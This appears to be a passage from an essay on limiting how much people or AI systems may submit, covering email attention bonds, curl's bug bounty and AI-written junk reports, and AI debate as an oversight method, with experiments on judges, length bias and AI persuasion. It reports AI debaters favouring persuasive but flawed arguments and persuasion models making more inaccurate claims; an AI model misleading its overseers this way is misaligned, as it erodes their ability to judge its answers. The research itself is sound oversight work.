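They also argue that the bond can sometimes do better than an imaginary perfect filter that blocks exactly the messages a recipient doesn't want. A sender with a lot to gain can in effect pay the recipient to read a message she would otherwise have discarded, and both may end up better off.

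But the recipient keeps the forfeited money, so she has a reason to set the price too high. Loder and colleagues derive formulas for the expected charge that is best for her and the one that is best for everybody, assuming that the values of messages are spread evenly over a range:

**best charge for everybody = average net cost of a message to the recipient**

**best charge for the recipient = half of (highest net gain to a sender + average net cost to the recipient)**

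Suppose that the time a recipient spends reading an average message from a stranger is worth five cents more to her than the message is, and that senders' gains range up to 45 cents. A charge of five cents is best for senders and recipient together, because senders then pay for the trouble they cause. The recipient herself does best by charging 25 cents, but she then receives half as many messages as she would at five cents, and some of the missing ones would have been worth sending.

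The recipient also has a reason to keep bonds from people whose messages she was glad to get. Loder and colleagues suggest reasons she might return them anyway. Returning a bond signals her interest, and a reputation for returning bonds attracts senders who could not otherwise risk the money. Recipients may also compete for the attention of busy senders, and two people who expect to exchange many messages save trouble by not charging each other.

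None of this applies well to a reviewer who judges a stranger's paper once and anonymously. If reviewers kept the bonds they declared forfeit, they could earn money by rejecting sound papers. Loder and colleagues mention a variant that removes this temptation by sending the money to a charity or the government. A conference could similarly put forfeited bonds into a general fund.

A critic writing on the blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objected that the email scheme would cost billions of dollars to build and be a constant source of fraud. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, warned that hijacked computers might make it unworkable. A spammer who controls someone else's computer could presumably risk the owner's money, so the bond would punish the owner instead of the spammer.

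### Paying with computer time

Instead of charging a fee, a system can require the sender's computer to do some work. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this against junk mail in the early 1990s. The recipient's system holds back a stranger's message until the sender's computer solves a puzzle that takes some calculation. The delay hardly matters to somebody who sends a few messages.

Loder and colleagues treat these puzzles as a kind of tax, because every sender has to solve them, whatever the message. Unlike a tax, the puzzles produce nothing that anyone can pass on to the recipient. Loder and colleagues also cite an objection from 2004. *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work*, by Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton, argues that spammers can use hijacked machines to solve the puzzles.

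It is hard to set a requirement that stops spammers without stopping everyone else. Suppose a sender's computer must spend ten seconds solving a puzzle for each message. An honest person who writes to 50 strangers a day needs a little over eight minutes of computer time. A spammer with 10,000 hijacked machines can send 86.4 million messages a day. To limit the spammer to one million a day, the puzzle must take 864 seconds. The honest person then needs 12 hours of computing for the same 50 messages, and a charity that writes to 1,000 new people needs ten days.

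Requiring senders to do computing work fails because spammers have far more computing power than other senders and don't pay for it. A bond can still treat two wealthy senders differently, because the refund depends on what they sent. Computing work can't be refunded, so it always acts as a fee.

### curl's bug bounty

The free software project curl recently had to choose between charging people to submit security reports and no longer paying for those reports. Its software transfers data over networks and runs on billions of devices, including phones and cars. From 2019 it ran a bug bounty programme, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. The programme paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

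According to Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, more than 15% of vulnerability reports used to be genuine, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. He blamed a flood of poor AI-written reports, along with people who had been misled by AI and hid it better. In an earlier post, *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. The team therefore spent 10 to 80 person-hours on reports for each real vulnerability when 15% were genuine, and 30 to 240 when 5% were. Some team members might have only three hours a week for the project.

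Rules that cost reporters no money did not work for the curl project. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Anyone the project banned could open a new account the next day.

People suggested that the project charge a deposit for each report and refund it if the report was good. A report with a 5% chance of earning $1,150 is worth about $57, so a deposit of a little over $60 would have made such a report unprofitable even if it took no effort to write. An expert with a 50% chance would still have expected to gain more than $500.

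Stenberg agreed that a charge would probably slow people down a lot, but thought it "rather hostile" for a project that wanted to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, had a system for collecting the money. Stenberg later added that international payments, refunds and complaints would create more work, and that a charge would put off some people with genuine findings. He did not rule out charging in the future.

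Instead, curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. In the decision formula, this lowers the value of acceptance rather than adding a fee. It is easier to administer, but it takes the reward away from experts as well as people who submit junk. Stenberg had accepted that the project might lose some highly skilled researchers.

Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl security moves again* that the flood of reports had "dried out substantially" by late February. He wasn't sure why, because the project had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time and some people may not have found the new address. Bounties can't fully explain the original flood, because HackerOne's figures showed that other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had not seen a meaningful rise in reports.

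In March curl returned to HackerOne without the reward. By May, Stenberg wrote, it was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, but almost all the nonsense reports had gone. According to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, and dozens of other large projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. This suggests that better AI tools were a major cause, so removing the reward probably explains only part of the improvement in quality.

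A bond would do little against this second flood, because people with accurate reports would get their money back. A fee could reduce the number of reports, but only by deterring some that identify real flaws. Curl instead stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) had thought the exception might persuade worried companies to buy contracts, but none did. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work. In late October, the project began handling all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could share the work. Stenberg conceded that this gives attackers longer to exploit minor flaws.

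The new reports would also make it hard to decide who should lose a bond. Of 45 findings that Stenberg discussed in late 2026, about five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. With a $60 bond on each finding, a rule that refunded only vulnerabilities would cost the reporters $2,400, while a rule that kept the bond only for mistaken findings would cost them $240. The first rule would discourage people from exaggerating, but also from reporting bugs worth fixing.

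Reporters already contest such decisions even with no deposit at stake. In February 2026, someone challenged curl's refusal to list a minor bug in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. MITRE, the organisation that settled the dispute, asked the project for its reasons again in May and in June, and Stenberg sent much the same answer each time. MITRE took more than four months to decide in curl's favour.

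## Limiting how many arguments a debater may make

The designer of an AI debate decides how many debaters speak, so a limit per debater also limits the total number of arguments. A limit per author doesn't do this for a conference, which can't control how many authors submit papers. If two debaters may make three arguments each, the judge hears at most six, and checking them at two minutes each takes no more than 12 minutes. Copying a debater doesn't add arguments unless the designer gives the copy a turn.

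However, leaving arguments out does more harm in a debate than at a conference. A conference that turns away an author's 21st paper can still judge the other 20 on their merits, but a debate judge has to answer a single question, and any argument the judge doesn't hear might have changed the answer.

### Hearing two arguments out of five

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies this problem with a small model. A judge must choose between two answers, one defended by Alice and the other by Bob. Five equally important aspects of the question each favour one answer or the other, and the right answer is the one favoured by at least three. Both debaters know which answer each aspect favours, but the judge does not.

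A debater makes an argument by revealing an aspect that favours their side. Debaters can't lie, so the judge doesn't have to check anything. A judge who could hear three arguments would ask Alice for three and accept her answer if she could produce them. But Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two arguments in the whole debate.

Since each aspect can go either way, there are 32 possible cases. A judge who sides with Alice whenever she can make any two arguments gets 10 of them wrong, because she can do this even when the other three aspects favour Bob. The judge would do equally well by learning one aspect at random and siding with the debater it favours. Better rules reduce the errors:

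| Who speaks | When the judge sides with Alice | Errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes two arguments | She makes any two | 10 |
| Alice makes two arguments | Both come from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both from 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both make one argument at the same time | Bob's aspect is not next to hers, with the five arranged in a circle | 5 |
| Alice makes one argument, then Bob replies | Bob fails to give one of the replies that the rule requires | 3 |

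Apart from the first row, these are the lowest error counts possible for each order of speaking. With the two groups in the second row, anyone with three aspects in their favour must have two in the same group, so Alice never loses when she should win. She wins wrongly only when exactly two aspects favour her and they belong to the same group, which happens in four cases.

The best rule of all lets Bob hear Alice before he replies, and specifies which replies count:

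| Alice raises aspect | Bob wins only if he replies with aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If only aspects 1 and 2 favour Alice, she should lose. But she wins by raising aspect 1, because Bob can't answer with aspect 2, which also favours her. The rule makes a similar error when only aspects 3 and 4 favour her. When aspects 1, 3 and 5 favour her, she should win but loses, because Bob has an answer to anything she raises.

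The order of speaking matters because the judge can use Bob's reply to infer something about the arguments he didn't make. Suppose Alice raises aspect 1 and Bob replies with aspect 3. The judge can infer that aspect 2 favours Alice, because Bob would have won by raising it, and so learns three facts from two arguments. Alice then has two aspects to Bob's one, and her answer is wrong only if both of the remaining aspects favour him, so she has a 75% chance of being right. When the debaters speak at the same time, Bob can't fit his argument to hers, and ten of the cases are decided by a coin toss.

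Under this rule, two equally informative facts can differ in strength as replies. Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already argue this way. They asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. In a second group of 62 students, whose opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% chose Brussels. The distance between cities is irrelevant to the question, but someone who answers Bangkok with Brussels may seem to be admitting that Manila would not have helped. Glazer and Rubinstein caution that more research is needed to support these small surveys.

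A human judge would struggle to remember the table of permitted replies, let alone justify it. In the five-city example, one rule that people could state in ordinary words requires Bob to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. Under this rule, the judge makes seven errors. If Alice speaks alone and must name two cities from the same group, the judge makes four. Adding an opponent can therefore make the judge less accurate if the rule for weighing replies is too crude.

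Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a debate that always leads to the right decision. Alice claims, without proof, that three aspects favour her, and Bob wins only if he can show that one of them favours him. If Alice really has three, Bob can't do this. If she doesn't, any three she lists must include one that favours Bob. The judge hears four claims but needs proof of only one, so a limit of one proof would allow this debate, but a limit of two claims would rule it out.

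### Checking one claim without an opponent

That last debate depends largely on Bob's ability to find the false claim. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study how well a judge can do without him. A single speaker makes a request, and the judge has time to check only one aspect of it. In one example, a job applicant describes how they performed in two previous jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one of the previous bosses.

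Suppose performance in each of two jobs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire anyone whose two scores add up to at least 1. If the employer always checks the first job and hires anyone who scored at least one half there, the decision is wrong 25% of the time. Letting the applicant choose which job to check, but requiring a score of at least two-thirds there, cuts the error rate to about 17%, and no other rule can do better.

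The employer has to raise the standard because applicants will choose their better job. If the employer let them choose but still required only one half, the error rate would be 25% again, and listening to them would achieve nothing.

Checking at random sometimes helps too. Suppose an applicant has had three jobs, each of which went well or badly, so there are eight possible cases. The employer wants to hire anyone who did well in at least two jobs, so he asks the applicant to name two that went well and checks one of them at random. Someone who did well in only one job has to name a bad one as well, and gets caught half the time. Added up over the eight cases, the employer makes 1.5 errors on average, while any rule without randomness makes at least two.

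With two aspects, the judge can always keep the error rate to one-third or less. If a share *d* of requests deserve to succeed, rejecting everything gives an error rate of *d*. If the judge asks for the full claim and checks one aspect at random, the error rate is at most (1 − *d*)/2, because this catches at least half of the undeserving speakers. The smaller of these two numbers is never more than one-third, which it reaches when *d* = 1/3.

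### Choosing three arguments out of thirty

A debater who may make only a few arguments has the same reason as the job applicant to be selective. Suppose 30 true facts are relevant to a question, and 20 favour Alice while 10 favour Bob. Without a limit, the judge would hear 20 arguments for Alice and 10 for Bob. With a limit of three each, the judge hears three for each side and can't tell from the numbers that Alice has the stronger case.

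Selection does more damage when some of the arguments are flawed. Suppose Alice has 30 arguments, 24 sound and six flawed. Nine would strike the judge as very convincing, including three of the flawed ones, which can be persuasive because they leave out whatever complicates them. If Alice picks three of the nine at random, a third of her picks will be flawed on average, compared with a fifth of the full set. The chance that all three are sound is 24%, compared with 50% if she picked at random from all 30. Alice doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training that rewards winning will favour the most persuasive arguments.

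The limit still helps a judge who checks the arguments. Checking all 30 would take an hour, but checking three takes six minutes, so a judge with ten minutes can examine everything Alice presents. A judge who relies on impressions would see fewer flawed arguments, but a larger share of the arguments would be flawed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured a version of this effect. Language models tried to change British adults' opinions on political issues in text conversations. In one experiment, a second model rated how persuasive each of 12 candidate replies was likely to be, and the person saw only the top-rated one. For open-source models, this selection moved people's opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

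That loss of accuracy is much smaller than in the invented example. The same model wrote all 12 candidates from the same instructions, so they may have been quite similar, and a more varied set could have a larger effect. But false claims didn't seem persuasive in themselves. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. The selected replies contained more claims in total, which suggests that inaccuracy was partly a side effect of saying more. A limit on the number of claims would remove the advantage of saying more, although a debater could still choose claims for how convincing they sound.

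One way to counter selection is to agree on an order of arguments in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker has several equally informative pieces of evidence and may show only one. The judge does best by ranking the pieces in advance. If the speaker shows the fifth piece, the judge should infer that the first four go against the speaker. This works only if the judge already knows what kinds of evidence exist, which is unlikely when the debaters know far more about the question.

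An opponent can also expose a poor selection, but doing so uses up some of the opponent's own arguments. If Bob has three arguments and uses them all to answer Alice's, he has none left for his own case. Alice could therefore gain by making three weak arguments that Bob can't safely ignore. A designer can prevent this by giving replies a separate limit, but must then decide what that limit should be.

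### How many replies a question needs

More replies let the same judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues show this with an idealised judge, a program that runs in polynomial time, and two debaters who always make the best possible move. Each turn is one statement by one debater:

| Turns | Questions the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those the judge can answer alone | P |
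| One | Those where Alice can supply evidence that the judge can check | NP |
| Two | Those where the answer depends on whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number, *n* | The same, with *n* alternating statements | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the size of the question | Those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory | PSPACE |

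The polynomial hierarchy consists of the sets of questions a judge can settle with no turns (P), one turn, two turns and so on, for every fixed number of turns. Theorists generally believe that each extra turn lets the judge settle more questions, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, any fixed limit on turns leaves some questions the judge cannot settle, however good the debaters are.

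Two turns are sometimes enough. Suppose Alice must name the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, and Bob may then name a better one. If the judge can compare any two destinations correctly, Alice can win only by naming the best, and the judge makes only one comparison. But if destinations can have hidden drawbacks, as Bali did, the debaters need more turns to raise and answer them.

In the prime-counting debate, the debaters need about 30 halvings to get from a billion numbers to one. If the designer stops them after ten rounds, about a million numbers remain, and the judge can't test them all. Alice could instead divide the range into eight parts each time, because 8^10 is just over a billion. The debate would then fit into ten rounds, but the judge would have to add up 80 subtotals instead of 60. A limit on rounds can therefore make each round longer without reducing the judge's work.

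A limit on new lines of argument does less harm, at least in theory. Irving and colleagues already have one in their debates, where a debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win because she hasn't answered his objection to Alaska. Perfect debaters lose nothing by keeping to one line of argument. But real debaters might pick the wrong one, and an honest debater who thought of a better argument halfway through would have to keep defending the worse one.

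### How little of a debate the judge has to read

The designer can also limit what the judge reads and let the debaters write as much as they like. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge needs to read. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, they define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that the judge must inspect in the question and the debate to be sure of the right answer.

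Their main technique, which they call cross-examination, works like this:

1. Everyone agrees on a calculation that would answer the question. It consists of simple logical steps, each of which combines two earlier values.
2. Alice writes down the result of every step.
3. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, or to the final result if it contradicts Alice's answer.
4. The judge reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it, and checks whether the result follows.

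If Alice's answer is false, either one of her steps is wrong or her final result contradicts her answer, so Bob always has something to point to. If everything she wrote is correct, he has nothing. The judge never looks at the other steps. The number of bits the judge reads is at most:

**log₂(number of steps) + 3**

The logarithm is the number of bits Bob needs to identify one step, and the other three bits are Alice's result and the two values it was computed from. A calculation with a million steps requires about 23 bits, and one with a billion steps requires about 33.

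Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the same technique to the judge's own reasoning. The judge asks Alice to write out the reasoning that determines who won, and Bob points to a mistake in it, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. This leads to their main theorem, which is that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that is the same for all questions of the same length. So for any question that a debate of reasonable length can settle, doubling the question's length adds only a fixed number of bits to what the judge must read.

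The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach at most 2ᵏ different positions. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must therefore read at least 20 bits. Choosing bits at random saves no more than about three bits, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. Their formula suggests that 20 is closer to the minimum. The limit is 43 bits if the number of steps in the judge's reasoning is the square of the question's length, and 63 bits if it is the cube. Both are still tiny compared with the debate.

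Cross-examination requires Alice to write down every step, so a limit on her statements would make it impossible. This is a reason to limit how much the judge reads rather than how much the debaters argue, and the debate in which Alice listed three unproven claims is another. But the figures don't apply directly to human judges, because a person needs to read whole sentences and know what they refer to, and 23 bits is less than three letters of ordinary computer text.

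The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which step is wrong, whereas with an obfuscated argument he doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't test the method on real language models, and they leave open whether a judge can read so little when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

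### How readers respond to more arguments

A long list of arguments may impress a human judge by its length. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984) in which readers who seemed to be relying on mental shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. If people have learned that strong cases tend to be longer, they may take length as a sign of strength. To notice whether the arguments are any good, they have to read carefully.

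Being involved in an issue seems to make people read more carefully. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that the quality of the arguments mainly influenced readers whom the issue affected personally, while the source's expertise mainly influenced the others. But the effect of quantity is not entirely reliable. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports an experiment that again compared nine arguments with three, and made some students care about the issue by letting them vote on their final examination questions. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement had a significant effect on its own.

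Experiments with language models are much larger. In the 2025 study, almost 77,000 people talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. They tried eight kinds of instructions, and the models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Across the eight kinds, they estimated that each additional claim went with a further 0.3 points of opinion change, so a lead of ten claims would correspond to about three points.

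Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. One version of GPT-4o made fewer than ten claims per conversation under other instructions and more than 25 when told to use information, while the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

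People don't seem to notice false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Across the groups in its main experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought the speaker had lied or made things up.

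These results don't explain why more claims are more persuasive, and the effect of a limit depends on the reason. If every claim adds a little, or if people treat quantity as a sign of strength, a limit should reduce undue influence. But if a long list works because it is more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, a debater who knows the judge well could choose that argument and lose little under a limit. The 2025 study is somewhat reassuring here, because telling the models about the person they were talking to made them only 0.4 points more persuasive.

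None of these conversations had an opponent who could answer the claims, and there is no right answer to compare political opinions with. Whatever effect the number of claims has, an equal limit for both debaters would at least stop one from winning by making more of them.

The 2026 study also shows roughly what a limit might achieve. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and as slow as a human debater's, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it became 4.2 points less persuasive. It still moved opinions by almost ten points, so it kept about 70% of its effect with a third of the claims. Because the messages were also shorter and slower, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in persuasion came from making fewer claims.

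## Limiting how long a debater may speak

A limit on length controls a judge's reading time more directly than a limit on the number of arguments does. At 240 words a minute, a person can read a 150-word speech in under 40 seconds, whatever it contains. But the time needed to check the speech can still vary widely, because the debater chooses how many claims to make. One debater might use the 150 words to explain a single claim and quote the evidence, while another makes ten unsupported claims of 15 words each. If every claim takes two minutes to check, the judge needs two minutes to check the first speech and 20 to check the second.

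### Fast talking in policy debate

Competitive debaters have spent decades learning to fit more into a timed speech. In policy debate, an American school and college format, two teams of two argue for and against a government policy. In high schools, the main speeches generally last eight minutes each and the rebuttals four or five. A debater speaking at 150 words a minute gets through 1,200 words in eight minutes, and one speaking twice as fast gets through 2,400. Many debaters therefore learned to speak extremely fast, which they call "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading". Spreading dominated school debating in the United States in the 1990s.

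Speaking fast gives debaters an advantage because judges, by convention, treat an unanswered argument as conceded. Debaters and judges track every argument in a shorthand record called the flow. The convention makes judging easier, because the judge can look for gaps in the flow instead of weighing every argument. But it also rewards a debater for making more arguments than the opponent has time to answer, even if they are all weak.

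The order of speeches can make this worse, although both teams have the same total time. In the high-school format with five-minute rebuttals, the team opposing the policy gives an eight-minute speech and a five-minute one back to back, and the other team then has five minutes to reply. If the opposing team makes an argument every 20 seconds, the other team has less than eight seconds to answer each of the 39 arguments.

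Critics complained that spreading excluded people and favoured teams that could afford to buy research materials. Schools can choose formats that are meant to depend less on speed, such as Lincoln–Douglas debate, a one-on-one format that emphasises values, or public forum debate, which has speeches of two to four minutes separated by questioning. But spreading reached other formats too. Shortening speeches doesn't by itself slow debaters down, because they have more reason to hurry when they have less time. Some judges ask debaters to slow down, or ignore any argument they couldn't follow. This removes the reward for speed, but judges have to admit when they can't follow.

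Counting words instead of minutes removes the advantage of talking fast, so written AI debates avoid that problem. Unanswered arguments can still mislead the judge, because AI debate treats an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence that the claim is true. Under a tight limit, the opponent might only have run out of space.

### The limits that AI debate experiments have used

Several experiments on debate have used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. Each debater defends one of two answers and can quote from the text. The judge either can't read the text or doesn't have enough time to read it properly.

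*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used the tightest limits. Experienced writers argued for each answer in at most 500 characters (roughly 80 words) and attached up to three short quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the arguments, the quotations and the story. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further.

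Those arguments did not respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges had five minutes for each judgment. They were right 72.2% of the time after reading the arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

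Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, could each write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation. The judge couldn't read the story but could ask questions, and decided after each round whether to continue. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

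Michael and colleagues limited length partly to keep the test meaningful. With unlimited space, the debaters could have quoted the entire story, and the judge would have known as much as they did. In practice, the average debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

They also deducted 0.05 from the judge's score for every extra round, to give judges a reason to stop. The penalty was small. Under their scoring rule, a well-calibrated judge who is 80% sure of an answer gains by continuing if another round will leave them more than about 82.4% sure of whichever answer they then favour.

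*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and fixed the number of rounds at three. Each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words per round, for a total of at most 900 words. A lone adviser could write up to 300 words per round, which kept the maximum the same. Debate's advantage therefore can't have come simply from giving the judge more to read.

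| Experiment | Limit for each debater | Rounds | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 500 characters, plus quotations | 1 | 194 online workers, with 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3% with the story and quotations, 68.0% with the story alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 500 characters in the opening argument, plus quotations | 2 | 16 selected freelancers, with five minutes per judgment | 72.2% | 74.8% with the story and quotations |
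| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters per turn | Chosen by the judge, 2.7 on average | People without the story | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 150 words per round | 3 | 21 people without the story | 88% | 78% with one adviser, 60% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 150 words per round | 3 | Language models without the story | 76% | 54% with one adviser, 48% with no help |

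The one-turn figures cover about half of that experiment's questions, those with a wrong answer that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers had found most tempting. The rows can't be compared with one another because the judges differed in what they could read and how much help they had.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended this work to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. They adapted Khan and colleagues' set-up, but every judge was a language model, usually a weaker one than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. On tasks where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but the results of that comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

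### Whether the limits themselves made a difference

Each of these headline results compares debate with some other way of helping the judge, so none measures the effect of a length limit. We also can't tell whether longer exchanges caused the improvement between the 2022 experiments and the 2023 one. Michael and colleagues let debates continue as long as the judge wanted, but they also let judges ask questions and withheld the story from them, and any of these changes could explain the better result.

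Some side experiments are more informative, because they varied the reading time, the number of rounds or the length of each argument.

In pilot tests for the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. The time limit was probably not the main constraint for most judges. In the full experiment, the median judge who saw arguments finished in 57 of the 90 seconds, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. But two minutes is very little time for a story of about 5,000 words, so the pilot tests can't show what an unhurried judge would have done.

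Extra rounds did not help AI judges either. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo, their strongest judge, stayed accurate as debates got longer, while the weaker GPT-3.5 became noticeably worse after the second round. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect. Each added round gives the debaters another chance to reply but also lengthens the transcript, so the extra reading could have cancelled out a benefit from the replies.

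Khan and colleagues came closest to testing length limits directly, in a small experiment with human judges before their main study. Debaters had to write either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words per argument, and the experiment collected 578 judgments on 32 questions. The whole series of experiments with human judges and GPT-4 debaters also varied the prompts and the methods of improving arguments. Across the series, accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged only from 86% to 92%, so length probably had no very large effect on these judges. The results are weak evidence about smaller effects.

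None of these experiments compared debates that differed only in whether they had a length limit. The 2026 persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shortened an AI's messages but also slowed them down, and it measured changes of opinion instead of correct answers.

Still, the results suggest that a short debate can be enough when a few quotations settle the question. They are weaker evidence about questions that need a long chain of replies. Debate theory predicts that a fixed number of rounds will leave some of these unsettled.

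Human judges' mistakes also give a reason to set a minimum length. Of the wrong judgments in Michael and colleagues' human debates, 25% came after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations. This would take more of the judge's time, but only where an unanswered argument may have decided the result.

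### Judges who prefer longer arguments

An AI judge may favour a speech simply because it is long. To measure this, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters who wrote more did better. Khan and colleagues also report that AI judges preferred longer arguments even when those arguments were worse.

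This preference had made it hard to tell whether their debaters were improving. In one method, a model criticised a draft argument and the debater then revised it. The revised arguments won more often, but many were also much longer, so their length could have caused the extra wins.

Khan and colleagues controlled the length of arguments before the judge saw them. They asked for arguments of about 100 words, generated three candidates for each one they needed, and discarded any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. If too few remained, they added back rejected arguments, shortening those that were too long.

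The method still allows one debater to submit 150 words and the other only 70. A narrower range would limit bias more, but it would force a debater with a short, complete answer to pad it.

Human judges may also prefer longer arguments, though less strongly. In the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues estimated that every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so length was a poor guide to which answer was right.

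But longer arguments may sometimes help people. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, nine said longer debate arguments were easier to judge and six saw no difference. Giving evidence for a claim takes more words than stating the claim alone. The survey asked about ease, though, and a confident, detailed argument could be easy to judge and still wrong.

A designer could instead leave speech length unlimited and correct the results for it afterwards. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good arguments 60% of the time, a long-winded debater who wins 60% of debates may be no better than its opponents. Correcting for length can make a ranking of debaters fairer, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong. It could also penalise a debater whose arguments are longer because they contain more evidence. Equal limits avoid both problems if both debaters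 use most of their space.

Debaters tend to use most of the length they are allowed. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the two sides together wrote an average of 1,319 of the 1,500 characters they could use in each round. A model trained to win before a judge that likes long arguments would have even more reason to fill its allowance. The limit a designer chooses therefore roughly determines how much the judge will read.

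GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and newer judges may have a weaker or different preference for length. Anyone using an AI judge would need to repeat the test with that judge, ideally with arguments that differ in length but not in content.

### When a refutation takes longer than the claim

A false claim may take one sentence while its refutation takes a page, in which case equal limits favour the debater who makes false claims. Parrish and colleagues give an example from the two-turn experiment, about an alien ship that was anxious to deliver its passengers unharmed. The wrong answer was that it was taking them to bounty hunters. The writer defending this answer argued that the ship's masters were probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That reply is short, but no quotation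 can prove it, and someone would have to search the entire story to confirm it.

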